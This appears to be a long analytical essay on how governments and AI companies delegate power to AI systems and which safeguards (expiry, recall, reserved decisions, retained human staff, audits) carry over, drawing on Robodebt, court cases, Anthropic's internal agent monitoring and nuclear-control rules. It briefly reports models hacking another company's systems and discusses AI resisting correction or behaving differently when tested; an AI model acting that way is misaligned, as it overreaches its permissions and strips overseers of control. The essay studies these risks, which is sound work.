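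A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. She called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet said no new legislation was needed. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after learning of their debts.

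Some outside checks worked, but the department avoided their consequences. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The department accepted these losses without appealing, so the unpublished rulings never became a precedent that would have stopped the scheme. A person who challenged a debt might have it cancelled, but the system kept sending the same kind of demand to other people.

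German law might have helped a little. Section 35a would not have barred the scheme for involving discretion, since the law fixed how much benefit each person was due, but it would have required a legal provision permitting the automation. Australia's social security law already had one, which let computer programs make decisions for which the head of the department was responsible. Requiring permission to automate is a weak safeguard if lawmakers grant it for a whole field and never examine the particular calculation.

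Robodebt also makes the tax office's position in *Pintarich* look worse. One part of the Australian government was demanding money on the basis of letters nobody had checked, while another refused to honour such a letter when it favoured the taxpayer.

### The argument that a machine is only a tool

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr made the best-known legal case for automation in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). They argued that US agencies could use machine learning to decide individual cases, and even to choose rules, within existing constitutional and administrative law. They compared an algorithm to a measuring instrument, such as the scales used to weigh lorries, which an agency can use without delegating anything to it.

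They also pointed out that a machine-learning system needs a mathematically stated goal, called an objective function. An agency might tell a system to minimise deaths from unsafe trucks for a given number of inspections, which is far more exact than the "public interest" standards that courts have accepted as an intelligible principle. The usual worry about delegating to private parties is that they will use public power for their own benefit, but an algorithm has no interests of its own. Officials would still choose the goal and answer for the results.

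This is fairly convincing for truck inspections, but many statutes have several goals and do not say how much each one matters. Somebody must then decide, for example, how many jobs to give up for cleaner air before the system can run. Coglianese and Lehr accept that humans have to make such choices, but in practice that person may be a contractor's engineer. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue that agencies often buy systems without noticing that the design settles policy questions.

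Danielle Citron and Ryan Calo raise a deeper objection in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Congress gives agencies power largely because they have expertise and can respond flexibly to individual cases. An agency that replaces its experts with a system it does not understand undermines Congress's reason for giving it power. The objection applies less to an agency whose experts use a system to extend their own work.

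Language models have also weakened the argument about objective functions. Developers train these models to predict text and then to give answers that people or other models rate highly. An official who asks one to draft a regulation gives it instructions in ordinary English, and nobody has stated mathematically what the draft should achieve. She is relying on the model to make some of the choices a ghostwriter would make about what the draft says, which a set of scales never does.

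### Announcements and practice in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet that would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. The decree that followed made Rama responsible for creating the virtual minister and for its work, so the legal power stayed with him. Reuters reported that the government gave no details of any human oversight. In December prosecutors had the head of the agency that built Diella placed under house arrest over alleged tender-rigging. The officials who ran the system had become the more obvious targets for anyone who wanted to influence it.

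American plans for writing rules with AI have gone further in practice, though not as far as some officials have claimed. In July 2025 The Washington Post described a presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, on an AI tool meant to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. According to the presentation, the tool had already made decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. A housing official told the newspaper that the tool had made several errors and misread the law, and the White House said it had not approved any single plan.

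ProPublica's *Government by AI?* (2026) reported that the Department of Transportation intended to use Google's Gemini model to draft regulations and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's top lawyer said the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and did not need them to be perfect, or even very good.

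Officials still have to approve a draft, publish it for comment and defend it in court, so Gemini's draft counts as advice under the D.C. Circuit's test. But the first draft of a safety rule settles many small questions, such as which aircraft it covers and how long operators have to comply. A reviewer may not realise that there were alternatives, whereas an official who spent months writing the rule would at least remember making those choices.

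Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, uses AI for more than drafting. In January 2026 it began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment. The companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare. Any decision to refuse payment must come from a licensed clinician, so formally the AI only makes recommendations. How much this protects patients depends on how freely clinicians can disagree with the AI, and clinicians who approve more treatment reduce their employer's earnings.

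### Gaps and signatures

The disability agency's points table could award eight points to anyone who cannot walk 50 metres "reliably". A computer can add the points, but somebody has to decide whether a man who manages the distance four days a week does so reliably. If the agency lets its AI model decide, the model will follow whatever pattern it found in past decisions. Human assessors would also have to interpret the word, but they would disagree, and some of the disagreements would reach a tribunal. The model might apply one interpretation to every claim, in effect making a rule that nobody chose.

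The agency could separate execution from choice again by defining "reliably" itself, for example as five days out of seven, so that the machine only counts days. German scholars regard something similar as a borderline case under section 35a, in which an authority limits its own discretion by internal rules and then automates what is left. A written definition lets people find the choice and object to it. But lawmakers often grant discretion so that officials can make exceptions. English courts have long held that an authority with a policy must still listen to someone who has something new to say, which a machine that only counts days cannot do.

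Execution can therefore be separated from choice when the relevant facts are already on record and the law's words have settled meanings, as with a person's age or the date of a payment. The recorded fact must also be the one the law requires. Robodebt failed this condition by using yearly income when the law required fortnightly income.

An official who has to sign each decision may rarely make a choice in practice, even though the agency can claim that the choice remains hers. In 2014 Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could receive. Job centre staff could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Staff had little time, and some feared having to justify a change to their supervisors.

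Suppose an official at the disability agency has to approve 120 recommendations in a seven-hour day. That leaves three and a half minutes for each, too little to read a medical file. Under the Carltona principle, her approval would still count as the minister's decision. Under the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich*, she might have made no decision, because she reached no conclusion. The reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the model made the decision before she saw it. How much she relied on the model matters only under the SCHUFA approach, and a claimant would need the agency's records to prove that reliance.

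## How an AI system differs from earlier recipients of power

An official who approves 120 AI recommendations a day relies on a system that differs from both a human subordinate and a fixed formula such as a points table. The comparison below covers all three.

| | Person | Fixed formula | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to keep the power | Income, status, fear of prosecution | None | None if intent alignment holds, though its vendor may have one |
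| Legal means to block recall | Sometimes, such as a president's veto | None | None |
| What outsiders can check | Public acts and stated reasons | Every step | Inputs and outputs, but only part of what happens between them |
| Reach of one mistake | Usually that person's own cases | Every case | Every case |
| Response to an unforeseen case | May make an exception | Applies the rule anyway | Hard to predict |
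| Effect of threatened punishment | Often a restraint | None | None on the model, some on the people who run it |
| Human skill after ten years | Survives in the recipient and his staff | Easy to relearn | May be gone |

### No office, no veto and a full record

People such as Yoon had a lot to lose by giving power back. An AI model has no salary or reputation at stake, and no law gives it a say in its own removal.

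An AI system can also leave a far better record. The disability agency could store everything its model received and produced, then run an old claim again with only the claimant's age changed to see whether the answer differed. It could not do this with an official, who would remember the file. The test assumes that the model behaves the same way when someone is testing it.

It is harder to read the record of what AI systems do than to keep it. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) working on its main internal platform at any one time. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, software checks every action beforehand and blocks about one decision in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach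 a person, so software does nearly all of the reading at that scale.

An intent-aligned model would also stop when its principal told it to, whereas Sulla left office only when he chose. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) doubts that anyone can count on corrigibility in a system far more capable than its overseers. The system might value being corrected, but only if someone had already solved the alignment problem. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system that capable. Or it might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be the kind of system Rost is asking about. He leaves open whether a capable system might decide for itself that accepting correction was the best way to keep people's trust.

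Today's models are much weaker than that, but they do not always stay within their instructions. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused some of its training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. However, OpenAI could pause the training without asking the models or winning a vote, whereas Congress cannot suspend a president's emergency powers that way.

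### Speed, copies and punishment

An AI system may act too quickly for anyone to intervene. In December 2024, members of South Korea's National Assembly had time to climb a fence and vote against martial law before the army could stop them. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture published by the Institute for Law and AI, Rozenshtein (2025) imagines a case that leaves no such time. A foreign AI probes the American power grid at 3:47 a.m., and within three minutes an American military system has disabled the attacker's networks. An officer learns of this at 3:51, and the president learns of it over breakfast. She could forbid similar operations in the future but could not undo this one. Most public work is slower, but many faulty decisions could still accumulate before anyone noticed. If a model decided 20,000 claims a week and the agency took four weeks to notice a fault, it would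 have about 80,000 claims to reopen.

Using the same model everywhere also spreads its mistakes. Suppose one assessor in a hundred wrongly treats a certain illness as minor. About 1% of claimants with that illness lose out, and their files stand out from the others. If a single model makes the same mistake in every case, all claimants with that illness lose out, and the agency has no correctly decided files for comparison. But the agency can correct one model in a day, while finding and retraining the careless assessors might take years.

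Punishment is a poor way to control an AI system. Lucius Manlius was prosecuted for overstepping his task as dictator, which presumably deterred other Romans from doing the same. The threat of being switched off would deter a model only if it were disposed to avoid being switched off, and that disposition would make it more dangerous. A legislature can still punish the people who deploy a model, but it has to show what they knew. An official can say she relied on the vendor's tests, and the vendor can say she used the model for an untested purpose.

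### When the recipient understands the principal better

Delegation normally works because the principal can judge the results. Congress cannot set interest rates well, but it can tell whether prices have doubled. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed a rough equality of mind between rulers and ruled, which he calls cognitive comparability. He argues that no one has needed to state this assumption because it has always been true.

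To see what happens without it, he imagines an AI system that is more capable than any human institution and is at least trying to do its job. The system has authority over one limited field, people can override it, and its mandate needs regular renewal. His six tests cover legitimacy, accountability, correction, freedom from domination, limited scope and resilience. The system still fails four of them, including legitimacy and freedom from domination, and he thinks better institutional design could not fix those two failures.

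Rost's most useful point is that safeguards can fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and eventually choose a new one, so one check can make up for a weakness in another. But all these checks require overseers who can judge the bank's work for themselves. If the overseers lose that ability, every check weakens at once, and adding another of the same kind will not help much. Rost finds the same dependence in the Roman dictatorship, where others had to be able to judge what the dictator was doing.

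Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw it. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, but required warnings about its limits. The developer kept the method secret. A court with enough authority could fix this by ordering disclosure, but disclosure would not help if the reasoning were beyond human understanding.

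Rost thinks the best argument for AI rule is that people should judge the system by its results, as patients judge a surgeon. He answers that someone still has to decide what counts as a good result and notice when the measure goes wrong. If appeals against the disability agency's decisions fell by half, the decisions might have improved or claimants might have given up, and the agency would need people who understood the claims to tell which. If people must rely on the system to tell whether a measure still tracks what they care about, the measure no longer provides an independent check.

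Rost also considers the objection that his conclusion is circular. He takes his tests from democratic theory, which requires citizens to understand and challenge their rulers, so a system that he defines as beyond their understanding was bound to fail them. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for central banks, emergency powers and the European Commission. This only partly answers the objection, because those institutions all consist of people. The system he describes is also hypothetical, and he offers no way to measure how large a gap in ability would be too large.

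But the gap can also widen because the principal loses expertise. An agency that has lost its experienced assessors cannot judge even an ordinary model's decisions.

### When nobody can do the work any more

When the recipients of power are human, someone usually still knows how to do the work. When Congress left deportation cases to the attorney general, his staff learned to decide them, and Congress could have hired those people if it had wanted the work back. If an AI system takes over, there may be nobody left who is learning the job, which would make the power harder to take back. This obstacle has no real parallel in the Roman, German or American cases.

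Staff losses make recall slower every year. Suppose the disability agency has 1,000 assessors when it adopts its model, then hires no more and loses a tenth of those remaining each year. It has about 350 after ten years and about 120 after twenty. If each assessor can train two newcomers over two years, and nobody else leaves, the agency could get back to 1,000 in about two years starting from 350 assessors, or about four starting from 120. These figures are optimistic because they assume that people who have not decided a claim for a decade can still teach others to decide them.

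The agency might not realise that it should take the work back, because its former assessors were the people most likely to notice bad decisions. It could escape a bad supplier by switching to another vendor's model, but it would still depend on a machine. The model could help train new assessors, though they would probably learn its mistakes too.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this problem dependency. Their other two concerns are whether officials can assess an AI system's decisions and whether citizens can contest them. They expect "failure by success", in which early gains lead a government to use more AI and lose the expertise it would need to reverse course.

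They tested how citizens feel about this in a survey experiment with 1,198 people in Britain. Each person read three short descriptions of government work on taxes, welfare and bail. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work, while others had AI doing it with clear benefits. The rest listed the same benefits but added a warning about dependence on AI, decisions that people could not challenge, or a lack of transparency.

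Reading about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the feeling of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Among those who read the warning about dependence, that feeling rose to 5.43, and trust fell below its level for human officials. Between 66% and 71% of those who read any of the warnings wanted the state to use less AI.

Telling people that the state is losing its ability to act will naturally make them feel less in control. But even the favourable description had this effect, which is harder to put down to the wording of a warning. No version warned people about lazy or prejudiced officials, so the experiment cannot show how they would weigh that danger against the state losing its ability to act. The experiment also did not measure whether officials lose their skills, which remains a prediction.

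### AI developers as principals

AI companies are handing their skilled work to AI faster than most governments are. The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* describes Anthropic as "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves".

Anthropic rates AI's part in a task on a scale from AL0, where it has none, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The company made these ratings itself, using internal records such as Slack messages.

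OpenAI used a different measure that month. It reported in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities". This too is the company's own assessment.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, as Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports, but METR was very unsure of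 that share. Researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

In informal polls and interviews, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said they thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, partly because people find it hard to estimate such effects. METR's outside assessment is also hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this drawback in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, but argued that publishing the details would help others go faster.

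On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this claim on what it expected from future models. On 9 November Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

Anthropic's use of AI agents is still delegation by the definitions used here. Anthropic can switch the agents off without anyone's consent. Claude led almost none of the work in February, so most of the people who used to lead it are presumably still there. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents also spend about 80% of session time waiting for human input.

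The same article reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring has fallen from 27% to 9%. Hiring figures do not measure skill, and a company may have many reasons to prefer experienced staff. But today's juniors would normally supervise this work in ten years.

For now, competition is probably a bigger obstacle to taking work back from AI. If METR is right, a company that did so could lose much of its recent speed while its rivals kept theirs. Agents left waiting for people also give managers a reason to involve people less. People might eventually stop setting the priorities as well. Gentic.news reports a comparison by Anthropic in which the company's best model chose a better next research step than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a next step is a much narrower task than deciding what a company should research, but a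 manager who saw such results every month might find it hard to keep overruling the model.

### Power without willing officials

Rozenshtein, a law professor formerly at the US Justice Department, worries about AI that obeys one person too well. An American president nominally directs nearly three million employees, but he can follow perhaps twenty or thirty issues. Officials misunderstand his orders, delay them or quietly resist. President Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would give orders as he had in the army "and nothing will happen".

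Rozenshtein argues that AI could remove this limit. Someone could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo and draft rule in the government. The model would apply the president's likely views even to matters the president had never considered, such as wetland permits and organic labels. Rozenshtein calls the result the "unitary artificial executive", after the theory that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. Eight months after his lecture, *Slaughter* moved the law closer to that theory by letting presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies.

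He describes four other ways in which AI could add to presidential power:

- Attacks using AI could justify emergencies that never end.
- Automated surveillance could let the government enforce every law against everyone.
- Personalised messages could drown out critics.
- Secret military systems could act too quickly and obscurely for Congress to oversee them.

The difference in enforcement matters most for delegation. Congress often sets harsh penalties on the assumption that officials will ignore minor violations. If an AI system finds every visitor who has overstayed a visa by a day and starts a case against each one, the same statute gives the president far more power than Congress expected. Courts would see no new grant of power to review, because the statute's wording would be unchanged.

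Earlier safeguards relied heavily on people whom an AI system could replace, such as the soldiers in Seoul who held back from clearing the chamber. An intent-aligned system would not hesitate in this way, so its obedience could endanger everyone except the officeholder.

So far the evidence for such control is thin. Rozenshtein's main real example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning, a much smaller task than directing an agency. A president who used AI to form opinions on everything would also depend on the model. Rozenshtein suggests that the president could check a small sample, but that would leave most decisions to whoever trained the model, or to nobody in particular. Like earlier principals, the president might then give away more power than he realised.

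### The cost of refusing

Rozenshtein still wants the government to use AI. He expects faster service and less bias, and he concedes that automated enforcement could be more accurate and consistent than human enforcement. Officials' discretion allows mercy, but it also lets an assessor act on a dislike of someone's accent or rush the last files on a Friday. If such an assessor wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant gains nothing from having had a person decide it.

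Suppose officials wrongly refuse 8% of valid disability claims, while a model with human supervision wrongly refuses 5%. With 100,000 valid claims a year, an agency that rejects the model will turn away 3,000 more people who deserve help. They are easy to overlook because they never learn that the other system would have approved their claims. Others may wait months for a decision that the model could have made in a day. Someone who opposes automation on principle should be able to justify that position to these people, who may not be satisfied by an appeal to human dignity if they cannot pay the rent.

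The argument depends on the model being better than officials, which an agency has to establish for each task. Rost cites research in which COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. Even a model with a lower average error rate can treat some group of claimants worse than officials did.

If the model is better than the human assessors, even keeping the power to take the work back harms some claimants. To keep its assessors in practice, the agency might leave a tenth of the claims with them. At the same error rates, about 300 more people with valid claims would lose out each year. But the 5% figure assumes human supervision, and supervisors who never decide a claim themselves will gradually lose the ability to spot a bad decision. The practice that harms those 300 people therefore also helps keep the supervision of everyone else's claims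 competent.

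## Which safeguards carry over to AI

One safeguard is to leave a tenth of the claims with human assessors, which earlier laws seldom had to require. Six others have longer histories. For each of the seven, the table gives its record, a likely equivalent for AI, and what would defeat it.

| Safeguard | Earlier record | Equivalent for AI | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated standards | American courts accepted phrases as vague as "public interest" | A written goal and ranked priorities that outsiders can compare with results | Vague words that the model interprets by itself |
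| Separate activator | Worked for early dictators, but not once Sulla's army made refusal unsafe | A body that gains nothing from the system decides when it starts and what it may do | An activator who relies on the recipient for advice or savings |
| Expiry date | Ended the 2026 import surcharge on time, but Hitler extended his own powers | Authority that lapses unless the legislature renews it, whichever system does the work | Nobody else can do the work on that date |
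| Recall by simple majority | Lifted martial law in Seoul; Congress lost it after Chadha | One vote switches the system off, with no veto for the executive or the vendor | A majority that cannot afford to use its vote |
| Non-transferable core | Limited what Germany could give the EU, but has never faced a government like Hitler's | A list of decisions that only a person may make | Officials who sign without deciding |
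| Retained human capacity | Human recipients mostly kept it without being told to | Staff who regularly decide some cases themselves | Hiring freezes and retirements |
| Outside review | Stopped a German budget manoeuvre, but not the Enabling Act | An auditor with its own experts and full access to records | A reviewer without money, access or expertise |

Recall and expiry are ineffective if nobody can take over the system's work. Reserved decisions need officials who can make them, and audits need people who can judge a case. At least four of the other safeguards thus depend on retained human capacity, which makes it more important than its short history suggests.

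### Standards and reasons

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) asks how much of AI governance people should delegate to AI systems. He draws on American administrative law because Congress and the courts already oversee agencies that know more than they do and may pursue different aims. He would give AI systems limited tasks under an intelligible principle and reserve some areas for people.

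Caputo would also require an AI system to give reasons for its decisions. A judge who cannot assess a chemist's conclusion can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons, rather than ones it made up later. Caputo thinks similar rules could partly make up for people being unable to follow an AI system's decisions. Researchers might be able to compare the stated reasons with the model's internal workings, which no court can do with an official. He would also have the system respond to public comments, since the people affected often know things that experts do not.

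One of Caputo's examples is an AI company with few people to test its models for dangerous behaviour. An AI system could decide which dangers they should look into, as long as it explained its choices and a person approved any large change. Caputo is less consistent about another example, setting the threshold at which a model needs a full safety evaluation. He suggests people may have to design critical risk thresholds themselves or closely direct their design, but later says AI could do much of this work if a person accepted or rejected the result. That person would need to recognise a bad threshold, which could be hard because the reason for using AI was that the subject is difficult.

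He calls his analysis preliminary, and some of the safeguards he borrows are better than others. The intelligible principle has seldom restrained Congress. The duty to give reasons is more promising, although it may need changes for AI. A language model can write a long, plausible explanation for any decision in seconds, without the work an agency has to put into one, so someone would have to check that the explanation was true.

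### Decisions reserved to people

A legislature could also keep certain decisions away from machines altogether. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Non-Delegable Core" of government decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgement that no rule can specify in advance. Under this proposal, a person must take part in making these decisions, and supervising from a distance or checking the results afterwards is not enough.

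Engin and colleagues base their argument on who answers for a decision. The public can remove or overrule an official, but a machine cannot bear responsibility. They leave open whether a machine might decide better than a person, and do not rely on the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's argument from the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. They add that the better a system performs, the harder it is for anyone to overrule, so technical progress increases the pressure to hand decisions over.

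They answer three objections:

- People write the rules that the system follows, so its decisions are really theirs. Engin and colleagues reply that these are the cases the rules did not foresee.
- A second AI system could check the first. They reply that this only makes the chain longer, because it still does not end with a responsible person.
- Algorithms can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but reply that it improves the decision without settling who answers for it.

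The last reply is incomplete because someone can be responsible for a decision without taking part in it. Under the Carltona principle, a British minister answers to Parliament for thousands of decisions he never sees. Engin and colleagues could respond that a human official still made each of those decisions, but their argument would then depend on something besides having a person to blame, perhaps a claimant's interest in having a person consider her case. They would need to weigh that interest against the harm to people whom a better system would have helped. They do accept that a government fails the public if it refuses to use a system that would clearly improve people's lives.

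They also leave later work to decide where the core begins in each field. This is a serious omission, because moral judgement could come into almost every welfare decision or only a few. Germany's section 35a has its own problems with discretion, but lawyers can at least argue about what it covers.

Engin and colleagues are more practical about decisions that do harm only in large numbers. A social media company rarely threatens anyone's fundamental rights by removing one post, but millions of removals can narrow public debate. Engin and colleagues want an institution that continuously monitors the overall pattern and can correct it, rather than a person involved in each decision. Such a body might have noticed that the Australian government kept losing tribunal cases over Robodebt.

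### Human control over nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to a non-transferable core for AI in their rules on nuclear weapons. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the statement.

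The statement is a summary of a conversation and has no force as a treaty, so either government could abandon it without breaking any law. It also does not define human control or provide for inspections. But both governments have a selfish reason to respect it, since neither leader is likely to want a machine that could start a nuclear war without his approval.

Five weeks later, the United States put a similar principle into its annual defence act. Section 1638, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section became law on 23 December 2024, according to the legal notes on CustomsMobile, but it contains no prohibition or penalty. Encode, the campaign group that helped to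 develop it, describes final authorisation as remaining "firmly under human control" in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, but the word "should" does not guarantee that.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stronger rule in June 2026. Its draft of the next defence act would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that, as of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the act, so the ban was not yet law.

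The draft would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on that too. Section 1638 even endorses the use of AI in early warning networks. A president with a few minutes to respond to a reported attack might have only an AI system's information about the missiles and the available targets. He would still make the decision, but about as independently as an official who has three and a half minutes to decide a disability claim.

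Section 1638 at least mentions the people who carry out the president's order. German law allows automation most readily in carrying out decisions, but with nuclear weapons it matters that people carry out the order, because an officer can question one that looks like a mistake. The soldiers in Seoul provided a similar check.

For other weapons, a Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not clearly define them. The Senate draft would add detail by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, that the system record how it selected targets, and that the Pentagon keep a register of failures and near misses. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to ensure the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut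 that office's funding by two-thirds, an easy way to weaken a reviewer without changing its legal powers.

### Who could refuse

Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, ask who authorised a government to use an algorithm. They draw on early modern Protestant thinkers who held that rulers govern under an agreement with organised communities, and that people may lawfully resist a ruler who breaks it. They argue that tribal governments, unions and tenants' councils today should be able to authorise or reject AI systems in their own fields. They would also keep government AI out of matters of conscience, and are uneasy about school districts that give pupils mental-health chatbots.

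Public housing is one of Mei and Broyde's more concrete examples. Federal rules recognise resident councils as the "sole representative" of tenants and let them advise on security, maintenance and the selection of residents. Mei and Broyde conclude that the councils should be able to challenge an AI system that screens tenants, and sometimes veto it. But a veto is much stronger than a right to advise, and Mei and Broyde leave open whether it might be an unlawful delegation of public power. Applicants would also have reason to worry, because a council of existing tenants may prefer a system that keeps new people out.

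The cases Mei and Broyde discuss are more useful on timing. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), New York City had stopped people's welfare payments and offered them a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first. An agency bound by that ruling could not let a model cut off someone's welfare before she had a hearing.

Mei and Broyde also cite Fibreboard v. NLRB (1964), in which a company replaced its unionised maintenance workers with a contractor without negotiating first. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain with the union, and Mei and Broyde would apply the same reasoning to AI at work. The federal law in that case does not cover government employers, but a city could accept a similar duty. A union would be a good enforcer of a requirement to retain human capacity, because its members would lose their jobs if the city let that capacity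 disappear.

### Promises that a company can withdraw

AI companies have also set limits on themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

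Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one company could let less careful developers set the pace, making the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its rivals pushed ahead. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the policy's emphasis on public reports about risk, but he worried that without a fixed point at which the company had to stop, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

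Both have a point. A pause by one company may achieve little, but Anthropic knew that it had competitors when it made the pledge. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. The new condition is also much harder for the public to check than the gold standard's wartime escape clause, because Anthropic judges whether it has a significant lead. A company can still pause without a pledge, as OpenAI did with some of its training in 2026, but outsiders cannot rely on it to do so.

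The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a similar weakness because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump and agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Illinois's audit law instead makes review a legal duty. A company can choose to leave the accord, but only legislators or a court can release it from a state law. The legal duty doesn't guarantee a good audit, because the auditor still needs independence and enough expertise to find problems.

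State laws are also vulnerable to federal pressure. Mei and Broyde describe Senate proposals to withhold federal broadband money from states that regulate AI. They compare this to Congress's threat to withdraw existing healthcare funding from states that refused to expand their programmes, which the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 2012. Their argument is fairly strong against threats to money that a state already depends on. But Congress can often override state regulation of business directly, so Illinois's law may survive only if Congress allows it.

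### A city's emergency housing

Suppose a city receives 60 applications for emergency housing a week and has 45 places to offer. Six caseworkers decide ten applications each. The city council, which has nine members, wants an AI system to do most of this work for a year. Its grant of power could contain all seven safeguards:

1. **Standards.** The system ranks people in immediate danger first, then families with children, then people with a serious illness, then everyone else. Within each group, those who have waited longest come first.
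2. **Activation.** Only the council may start the system or give it new tasks. The housing director, whose budget benefits from it, may not.
3. **Expiry.** The city's authority to allocate housing by machine ends after twelve months unless the council votes to renew it. Switching to another system does not restart the clock.
4. **Recall.** Five council members may end the arrangement at any time. The mayor cannot veto their vote, and the vendor must hand over all records within a week.
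5. **Reserved decisions.** Only a trained caseworker may refuse an applicant or remove someone from housing, and must hear that person first.
6. **Capacity.** The city keeps three caseworkers. Besides handling refusals, they decide six applications a week without seeing the system's ranking.
7. **Review.** Every three months the county auditor checks 50 files and publishes the errors.

For ten months the system does well, and the average wait falls from nine days to four. But the city freezes hiring in month four, and by month eleven all three caseworkers have left. A new caseworker needs three months of training from someone experienced.

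The system's authority expires in a month. If the council does not renew it, nobody will be able to place the 60 people who apply for housing each week. Five members could use the recall clause to end the arrangement now, but that would cause the same problem. The council still has every legal right in the grant, but by the definitions used here it has abdicated, at least until it can find or train more caseworkers.

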